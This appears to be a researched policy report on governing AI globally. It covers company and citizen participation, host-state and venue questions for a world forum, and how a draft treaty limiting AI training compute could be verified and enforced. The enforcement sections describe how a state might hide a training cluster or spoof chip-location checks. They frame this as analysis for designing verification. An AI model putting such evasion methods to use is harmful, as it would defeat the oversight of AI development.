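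Sam Altman was scheduled to brief the Security Council in September on what AI means for international security. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed it in July 2023. The Council can invite anyone it considers competent to give it information, but its guests have no vote.

Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, thinks AI companies should attend more often. He told Stokel-Walker that they keep asking governments to act together on safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. He also sees a wide gap in expertise between the companies and the officials meant to restrain them. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's Scientific Panel, said that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. A forum that excluded the companies might write rules that nobody could apply.

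But the companies would also help write rules for themselves. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission shows how this can go wrong. Its members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon but no one from civil society or academia, as an open letter complained. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working on the ground are the first to hear from people AI has harmed. The US and Chinese governments are also missing from the commission, though American companies are well represented.

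The commission makes no rules, so little harm may come of it. The Évian summit could make commitments, so it is a better test of how executives affect a meeting, and the evidence from it is mixed. The leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online that calls for safety by design, which will cost some of the companies money. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers to report how they manage risks, even though G7 ministers had updated it in May. Nobody has shown that the companies had anything to do with the omission.

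The safest arrangement is probably to let companies give evidence in public but not vote. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, goes further and gives employers a vote. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and all four vote independently. An AI forum might give one vote to developers and one to the people who use AI or lose work to it. Most countries have no frontier developer, however, so their company delegates would mostly represent firms that buy AI from abroad. These delegates could be a useful check on the few firms that sell it.

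### Landemore's citizens' assembly

All these rules let governments or companies decide, the two groups Hélène Landemore least trusts to set the pace of AI. In September 2026, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of governments and companies.

They think Washington and Beijing are in an assurance game, and so are the American companies, which use the fear of China as their best excuse for not slowing down. They call it by its older name, the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

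Landemore and Tang say that rivals in this position need verification and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the result. Citizens with no stake in any company or ministry might be more credible witnesses.

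Selection by lot is meant to provide that independence. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for using it to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. People chosen at random don't have to win an election or please an employer, and lobbyists cannot know in advance whom to cultivate. If the organisers drew 100 people in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. At least 93 of the UN's 193 members would have no participant, and most of these would be the small states that gain the most from a system of one vote per state.

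Independence from governments would be hardest to secure in countries that punish dissent. The 17 Chinese members would almost certainly worry about going home after saying publicly that their government was moving too fast. The American members would be freer to speak, but many Americans would doubt a verdict that depended on members who could not speak freely. The organisers would also choose the experts who brief the members, and each government would want to know who those experts were.

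Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a three-stage plan in August. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. The answers would produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People from many countries would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The UN would convene this last stage so that the companies that began the process did not end up owning it.

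The opening stage would be less independent than Landemore wants, because the companies' own models would collect and summarise the answers. She acknowledges the problem and cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She would accept an imperfect draft because it would be quick, and let the slower stages correct it.

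### What earlier assemblies achieved

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis before and during the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. Its organisers chose 100 places on a map by lottery, weighted towards densely populated areas. Local groups found several willing people near each place, and a second lottery chose one person per place, balancing age, sex, education and views on climate change. The 100 members, from 49 countries, met online with interpreters for several weeks and agreed on a declaration, which showed that ordinary people who share no language can do this kind of work. The declaration had little visible effect on the negotiations in Glasgow.

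Other exercises have been larger but shallower. In June 2015 about 10,000 people in 76 countries debated climate and energy policy on a single day, mostly with others from their own country. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries, though answering an interviewer is closer to a survey than a debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that citizens' panels have usually involved only tens or hundreds of people. With 100 members drawn at random, chance could move a vote by about ten points in either direction, so a result of 55 to 45 would be weak evidence of what the world's people think.

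Supporters are trying to make such assemblies a regular part of global governance. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) described a permanent successor to the 2021 assembly, which would begin with climate and might later take up AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants the UN's Global Dialogue to include citizens' deliberation, and in July 2026 it sent recommendations for the next session.

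Even a well-run assembly might be the wrong body to set the pace of AI. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at setting norms but poor at diagnosing technical incidents or choosing an emergency response, which require specialised knowledge and speed. Setting the pace involves both questions of values and technical questions. Citizens can judge how much risk of disaster is acceptable in exchange for faster cures, but they are less able to judge whether a new model exceeds that risk. An assembly could reasonably set the acceptable level of risk and leave the measurement to evaluators whom the AI companies do not pay.

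Another objection is that nobody has to obey Landemore's constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which no court can enforce but which gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. AI could change a great deal in that time. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That might persuade Brazil or Italy, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

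National assemblies have changed the law when a government had arranged in advance for a next step. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened many others. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars should pay more attention to enduring publics, the lasting groups of citizens who can shape what others do. This suggests a reason why short-lived assemblies are easy to set aside. Their members go home when the assembly ends, and a government that ignores them faces no organised group of voters. A global assembly on AI would be weaker still, since no world parliament exists to receive its verdict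 and no world electorate exists to confirm it. To affect the pace of AI, it would need Washington and Beijing to promise beforehand to at least put its recommendations to a formal decision.

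## Where would it meet?

The government that hosts a world forum controls who can enter the country, and a vote is of little use to a delegate who is kept out. The host also often draws up the guest list and the agenda, and its choice of venue affects how much other governments must spend to attend.

### Getting in

Most international organisations have a host-state agreement, a treaty with the country where they are based. It usually protects the organisation's buildings from searches, gives delegates legal immunity for their official work and obliges the host to let them in. The UN made its agreement with the United States in 1947. Its clauses on entry, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *1947 Accord Between U.S., U.N* (1988), bar American authorities from impeding travel to or from the New York headquarters by member states' representatives, UN officials and certain others, even if their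 governments are on bad terms with Washington.

The United States reads the agreement more narrowly. It says it can refuse visas for reasons of security, extremism or foreign policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video*. The foreign policy reason could apply to almost any rival.

In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. An Assembly resolution, *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), called the refusal a violation of the host's legal obligations. The American mission replied the next day that it considered the refusal "fully consistent with the Headquarters Agreement", according to the UN's record. On 2 December the Assembly voted by 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva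 from 13 to 15 December. The vote moved only that agenda item, although Bociurkiw (2026), in *The Great UN Guest-List Purge*, recalls the entire Assembly moving. The UN could arrange this in eleven days only because it already had a large conference centre in Geneva.

In August 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and 80 other officials shortly before the Assembly's annual meeting of leaders (Lee, *U.S. revokes visas of Palestinian president, other officials*, 2025). The US government said that Palestinian bodies had broken past commitments and undermined the prospects for peace. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by pre-recorded video (UN News, *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal*, 2025). The United States refused him again in 2026, and the Assembly again allowed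 a video. It also let other senior Palestinian officials take part by video for the next year.

The country that hosts a meeting can keep delegates out, even when another country chairs it. As president of the Security Council in May 2026, China convened a debate on the UN Charter. Iran's foreign minister and a Russian deputy foreign minister were due to speak, but the United States denied them visas, according to PassBlue's *US Blocks Iranian and Russian VIPs From Participating in Security Council Debate* (2026). That September, Bociurkiw reports, visa refusals cut Uganda's delegation to the General Assembly from its usual 30 to 50 officials to five.

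Visa refusals are the exception. The United States told a UN committee that it had issued 99 per cent of visas for the 2023 gathering of leaders, the United Nations reported. But even one refusal can exclude the person a negotiation most needs.

The G20 has no founding treaty or host-state agreement, so its host has much more freedom to choose whom to invite. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, Rubio (2025) announced that the United States would not invite South Africa, a founding member, to any G20 meeting during the American presidency in 2026. He accused its government of racism and of sabotaging negotiations, and he invited Poland. Dominican Republic Post's *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026) adds that the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have not been invited to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December either. According to the Council on Foreign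 Relations, the US Treasury secretary complained that "the G20 has become the G100" after 42 countries sent delegations to the 2025 summit. That is a reason to invite fewer guests, but it does not explain leaving out a member.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, asked Washington to invite South Africa to the G20 summit, but it didn't. By October, South Africa's ambassador was saying his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host (Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub*, 2026). Missing a year does limited harm in a forum that meets for decades, but South Africa would have missed all of a congress that met only once to write the rules for AI.

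An AI forum would also need people whom older host-state agreements were hardly written for, such as engineers from Chinese companies under American sanctions. Its agreement with the host state would have to cover technical advisers and invited experts as well as diplomats, and set a deadline for visa decisions so that the host could not exclude people by delaying their visas.

### Setting the agenda

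France had agreed to host, in November 2024, the next full summit after Bletchley, but it postponed the meeting to February 2025 and renamed it from a safety summit to the "AI Action Summit". Tech Policy Press quotes France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, as saying that a focus on safety tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". She also wanted to show that governments were not "just meeting to meet". The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

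The change pushed the safety discussions off the main programme. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participants hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussed the *International AI Safety Report* in a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, so other governments had no session in which to ask why several of those companies had published no safety framework.

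Paris did achieve things that a narrower summit probably would not have. It drew far more countries than Bletchley had. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists two main initiatives, a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI and Current AI, the public-interest foundation, which had ten founding countries. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called Current AI the most significant outcome. France also benefited, since President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and a host that wants investors has a reason to prefer optimism to warnings.

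Even so, France did not get everything it wanted. RUSI's commentary on the summit cites a report in *The Times* that the United States wanted the final statement to omit existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the UN. A powerful country can therefore shape a meeting that another country hosts, and in this case the United States then refused to sign the statement.

The same commentary advised against returning the next summit to Bletchley's aims, because combining safety, investment and inclusion would weaken all three. It recommended separate talks on safety. A world forum with a permanent secretariat could achieve something similar by requiring certain items on every agenda, including a report on whether companies had kept their promises. Hosts could add topics but not remove the required ones.

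### Crowds and small delegations

Britain invited only about 100 people to Bletchley, according to PauseAI. The New Delhi summit, the largest in the series and the first in a developing country, lasted five days and included an exhibition that drew tens of thousands. The Korea Times' *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reports that some visitors complained of poor organisation and of crowded, chaotic entrances and exits. There is no sign that the crowds affected the declaration, which governments had largely negotiated among themselves, but the crowding is a good reason to hold a trade fair and a negotiation in separate buildings or separate weeks.

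Large meetings are hardest on small delegations. If a meeting runs five sessions at once, a country with two delegates misses three of them. Attending many meetings is also expensive. If each trip costs $5,000 per person, sending three people to four AI meetings a year costs $60,000. That is a trivial sum for Germany, but it is enough to pay several officials in a poor country, who might do more good writing its AI laws.

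A country with a diplomatic mission in the host city avoids much of this, because its staff can attend without a flight or a new visa. These staff are also harder to shut out. When the United States refused visas to the Palestinian delegation in 2026, diplomats already accredited in New York still represented the Palestinians, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026). But resident diplomats rarely know much about training compute, so a small country would still want an expert available by phone.

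### How Shanghai was chosen

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 with Shanghai as its provisional seat, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Officials said the city had a "first-mover advantage in AI" and could gather resources and expertise from around the world. The founding agreement confirmed the choice a year later. States that wanted the organisation had to accept Shanghai as its seat, so there was no contest to host it like those held for other bodies.

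Most of the early reactions in Pandaily's survey are favourable. A Spanish-language newspaper saw a commitment to multilateralism and help for developing countries, while Japan's *Asahi Shimbun* saw China as eager to set international rules for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no government had formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony. The founders then included Brazil, Serbia and Cuba as well as Russia and Belarus. It is hard to say how much the location of the seat put other countries off. They might also have stayed away if China had proposed basing WAICO in Geneva, though a neutral city would have made the offer harder to dismiss as a Chinese project.

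Rivals have settled such questions before by choosing a neutral country. In 1957, during the Cold War, the International Atomic Energy Agency set up its headquarters in Vienna. Both superpowers could accept Austria, which had declared permanent neutrality two years earlier, after American, Soviet, British and French troops left.

The UN Environment Programme went to Nairobi because developing countries, which had a majority in the General Assembly in 1972, wanted a UN headquarters of their own. Every earlier one was in Europe or North America. Critics have complained ever since that the programme is too far from the agencies and diplomats it is meant to influence. A majority of states could also choose where an AI forum meets without persuading the strongest states to take it seriously.

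### Five cities compared

The table uses Nairobi as its example of a capital in the global South because the UN already has a headquarters there. The last column is a judgement, since neither government has named a city it would accept for a new world forum.

| City | Entry | Neutrality | Existing missions | Distance | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Generally reliable | Neutral, though Russia disputes this since Switzerland adopted EU sanctions | About 180 states | Convenient for Europe; far for the Pacific | Probably acceptable to both |
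| New York | Repeated visa refusals | Belongs to one of the rivals | Nearly every state | Convenient for the Americas; far for Asia | Beijing would probably resist |
| Vienna | Generally reliable | Militarily neutral, but in the EU | Many, but fewer than Geneva | Much like Geneva | Probably acceptable to both |
| Shanghai | WAICO's arrangements are untested | Belongs to the other rival | Consulates; embassies are in Beijing | Convenient for East Asia; far for Latin America | Washington would almost certainly refuse |
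| Nairobi | Existing UN host agreement | Close ties to both rivals | More than 100 states | Convenient for East Africa; far for the Pacific and the Americas | Possibly acceptable to both |

In 2023 Austria let Russian parliamentarians attend a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Vienna even though they were under EU sanctions, saying that its duties as host obliged it to give them visas. Switzerland can't guarantee that delegates will be able to reach Geneva, because it doesn't control the airspace around it. In 2022 Russia's foreign minister cancelled a trip to UN meetings there because the surrounding countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft.

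Geneva is still the strongest candidate for a worldwide forum. The ITU and countries' diplomatic missions are already there, and American and Chinese officials chose it for their first government talks on AI in May 2024. Its main drawbacks are high prices and long journeys for delegates from many poorer countries. A travel fund could ease both for much less than a new headquarters would cost. Vienna would suit an agency with inspectors, who could learn from the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the forum mostly helped countries gain access to AI, meeting in Nairobi would put it closer to the people it served.

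Moving the meeting to another city, such as Geneva, would not win over a government that objects to the forum itself. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI".

### Rotation, twin seats and video

The AI summits and the G20 rotate among host countries, which spreads the cost and lets more countries lead. But each host can also narrow the agenda or the guest list, so rotation is safer if a founding text fixes who may attend. The climate conferences rotate too, and if governments cannot agree on a host, the meeting goes to Bonn, where the secretariat is based. Australia and Türkiye both wanted to host the 2026 conference, and they agreed in November 2025 that Türkiye would host while Australia led the negotiations. An AI forum could likewise have one country host each meeting and another chair it.

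Having two seats, perhaps one in Shanghai and one in the United States, would flatter both powers, but either could keep delegates out by closing its border. Two seats also cost more than one. The European Parliament moves between Brussels and Strasbourg every month, and the EU's auditors estimated in 2014 that staying in Brussels would save €114 million a year.

A backup venue would be cheaper. The Toda Peace Institute suggests that the General Assembly plan for meetings in Geneva or another UN city in case the host obstructs access. It concedes that moving at short notice would be difficult, but thinks that even signalling the option would help. An AI forum could write such a rule into its host-state agreement, so that a session would move automatically if the host refused a delegate a visa. The rule would need a limit, because a government could disrupt a meeting by nominating a delegate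 whom the host was sure to refuse.

Meeting by video is the cheapest way to avoid both visas and air fares. It works well for speeches and expert advice, and a small country could send one diplomat while its engineers followed from home. It is worse for bargaining, much of which happens in corridors, and for discussing secrets such as the location of chips. Time zones are also a problem, since a session that starts at 2 p.m. in Geneva in winter starts at 9 p.m. in Beijing and 1 a.m. the next day in Fiji.

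Remote voting also needs rules that every member trusts. When the pandemic closed the UN General Assembly's hall in 2020, the Assembly passed texts by a silence procedure. Any of the 193 members could block a draft by objecting within a set time, usually 72 hours. Otherwise, it passed.

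## Could its decisions be enforced?

A vote in a world forum changes little if a government can ignore the result without penalty. To enforce a limit on AI, the members would have to detect a suspected breach, trace it to a government or company, judge whether it was a violation, and penalise whoever was responsible. If any of these steps fails, the violator goes unpunished.

Governments already have some of the tools they would need to enforce a global forum's decisions. They can find very large data centres by satellite, and they know how to impose sanctions. But no treaty limits AI training, so nobody has the authority to rule that a country has gone too far. No country could safely punish the United States or China, either.

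### The draft superintelligence agreement

The fullest attempt to solve these problems on paper is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which sets out a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it.

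Their draft would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. PauseAI's proposed limit is ten times higher than the draft's. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before the model is dangerous, and because better training methods would make any cap less effective.

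Inspectors cannot count operations in a building they don't know about, so the draft also covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

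The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist with a smaller cluster could hardly break the ban by accident.

Since developers could get around a compute limit by finding better methods, the draft would also restrict research on how to train general-purpose AI, spread a training run across many sites, and make AI chips more powerful. It would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban the rest. Each country would need an agency to penalise people who broke the rules. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop progress once compute is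 capped.

All countries could join, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could add members. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that kept the registers, coordinated inspections and proposed changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries would attend a review conference every three years. This is much closer to an agreement between two powers than to a world congress, though it does give control to the countries where compute is concentrated.

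Members would normally be barred from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues rely on this to persuade countries to join. If a member broke the rules, the Council could impose extra monitoring, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits "protective actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member with credible evidence could take such action against any country, inside or outside the treaty, and the Council would review it afterwards.

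The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and they sketch one way the treaty might come about. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance and exchange confidential lists of their data centres. After testing ways of checking each other's chips, they would negotiate the binding limits. Each stage would be useful even if the two countries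 went no further.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and some benefits of better systems, and that inspections could leak secrets. They accept that governments could abuse the new powers to watch researchers and data centres, but think an unregulated race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They also admit that a secret state project might defeat the treaty, and that the treaty's numbers are guesses.

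### Ways of checking

Inspections and interviews, two of the methods such a treaty would need, are ready now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the technical alternatives needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. How soon countries could check on each other therefore depends partly on how many foreign inspectors they will let in.

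**Counting chips.** Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. Tracking is practical because the chips depend on a few suppliers, including Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and the only three firms that make the high-speed memory. Counting at the factories would catch new chips that went missing on the way to a declared site, but it would miss those sold before the counting began. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

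A register could start soon, but it would need a way to confirm that a chip was still where its owner claimed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that nobody yet uses for export controls, in which trusted servers time how long a chip takes to answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and must go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but not nearer. The owner might still cheat by extracting the secret key with which the chip identifies itself and letting another device answer. Meters built into the chip to count its operations would take longer to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that such mechanisms have low technological readiness and no working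 prototypes.

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Inspections can reliably check what a country has declared, but they miss whatever it has hidden unless inspectors are told where it is and have the right to go there.

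**Monitoring data centres.** Even after a data centre is declared, inspectors need to know what its chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding such training from the meter is expensive. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Each group can then still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but the groups cannot efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result, but they would need a computer that both rivals trusted with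 their secrets. All these checks are easier than detecting whether an existing model is being used for forbidden research, which would require examining what people ask it.

**Intelligence gathering.** Satellites can find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s without the host country's permission, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that analysed satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Governments could begin this work today, and probably have. But a country that deliberately hid a site could avoid detection more easily than these figures suggest, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

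**Whistleblowers.** A technician or researcher can reveal a project that satellite images would not show. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reviews 28 methods and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects. Governments could set up reporting channels almost immediately. In the United States, the securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But a small, loyal team may include no one willing to talk, and in a police state an informant may be killed before they can claim asylum.

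Whistleblowers matter most for enforcing the research limits, because an experiment can use far fewer chips than a training run. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

The table shows how the problem changes with the size of a hidden site. The deadlines are how long Scher and colleagues would give authorities to find and register clusters of each size after the treaty takes effect.

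| Size in H100s | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Deadline for registration | Outward signs, if nobody hides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large site, often publicly reported |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or chillers unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Almost none; it fits in a shipping container |
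| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Electricity use equal to about 20 homes |

Electricity records could help with the bottom row. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a violator who spreads a training run over many small sites, each behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 sites in the United States use enough power to hide 16 chips. The violator would need roughly 130 of them to complete a run of 10^26 operations within two years. If inspectors chose sites at random, fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the violator's sites. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

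The draft's own limit would be far harder to police in this way. One site with 16 chips could reach 10^24 operations in two years, and inspectors would have to make about 110,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding a single site among 235,000. At a limit of 10^27, a violator using one site would need to run about 20,000 H100s for two years, and satellites can usually spot a building large enough to hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with numerical limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. The lowest limits leave the widest margin of safety but are the hardest to enforce.

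Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the power company's data. That assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for private violators. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and it cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Each site was stealing about as much power as 16 chips would use. The method is much weaker if the government owns the hidden site, because the government could falsify the records.

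### One hidden data centre

Suppose a treaty member installs 20,000 H100s in a hall beside an aluminium smelter and does not declare them. The site draws about 32 megawatts. Running at half speed, the chips pass the draft's limit in 14 hours and reach 10^26 operations in about two months.

Other countries might well fail to **detect** the secret data centre by counting chips, since its 20,000 are only about 2 per cent of the million or so that nobody has traced. Satellite images would normally reveal a data centre of this size, but the smelter would account for the heat and the power lines. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting every smelter. The staff may be more likely to expose the site. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one repair a year, or some 1,250 repairs a year here. The electricians and cooling engineers would also know that they had built something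 unusual. The chance of a leak therefore grows with time, but the first illegal model could be finished before anyone talks.

Once another country knows about the building, it still has to work out who is behind the project. The host government might blame a private company, which might say it had rented the chips to a foreign customer who controlled them from abroad. The draft partly addresses this by making each state responsible for stopping violations on its territory, whoever commits them. It still matters who gave the orders, because a government that was deceived by a company needs help, while one that built the site itself needs a reason to stop. Serial numbers could show who bought the chips. An intelligence agency might know more but refuse to say how it knows. Other governments would be wary of taking its word, since American claims about Iraq's weapons, made to the Security Council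 in 2003, turned out to be wrong.

The Council would probably want an inspection to judge the case. Under the draft, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then ordered a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The whole process could take little more than a week, but in one week the 20,000 chips could perform twelve times as many operations as the draft allows for an entire training run.

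The process could also stop before the inspection, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Council. If the smelter were in China or the United States, that country could block it. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Even so, Scher notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection. Governments may fear that it would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused would demand one in return.

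Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That would make the decision less political, but the United States and China would have to accept in advance that a judge could send foreigners into their most secret buildings. The draft instead lets each country monitor the other through its own intelligence services and gives both everything the technical body learns. If the evidence pointed to one of them, the other would know, but the Council could not act.

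The power to **penalise** is just as uneven. If a smaller country owned the site, Washington and Beijing could together cut off its supply of chips, which would hurt within a few years as its existing ones aged. They could also impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, destroy the building. But destroying it might come too late, because the owners could copy the model before inspectors arrived. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a hand-sized drive. Even if inspectors confiscated the chips, they may never be sure that they had recovered every copy of the model.

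If the United States or China owned the site, the other could do little except resume its own development. That may be a serious penalty, because the violator would be back in the race it had joined the treaty to escape. Bombing the site would be far more dangerous. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on its territory. The legal basis for a strike is also doubtful, because the draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack.

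As in the prisoner's dilemma, penalties have to be heavier if inspectors seldom catch violators. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a violator gains G if it escapes detection, loses L if it is caught, and is caught with probability p. A violator gains on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so inspectors can deter cheating only if p is at least G / (G + L). A 25 per cent chance of detection is enough if the penalty is three times the gain, but inspectors have to catch nine violators in ten if the gain is nine times the penalty.

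A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would put the gain, G, very high, and sanctions would be unlikely to match it. One that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would see no gain and would hardly need deterring. Scher and colleagues rely largely on the second view becoming common among world leaders, so their treaty would be least effective against a leader who did not agree with them about the danger.

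### How earlier treaties fared

Countries have argued over vetoes since the start of nuclear arms control. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto, since America's friends had a majority in the UN. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if the leading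 country asked its rival to submit to controls before the rival had caught up. The draft superintelligence agreement keeps the veto, which would make it easier for the United States and China to sign but harder to enforce against either of them. The two countries are also more evenly matched than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, because China already builds competitive models. However, Baruch's authority would have taken over a young industry that governments ran, whereas private companies own most of the world's AI chips.

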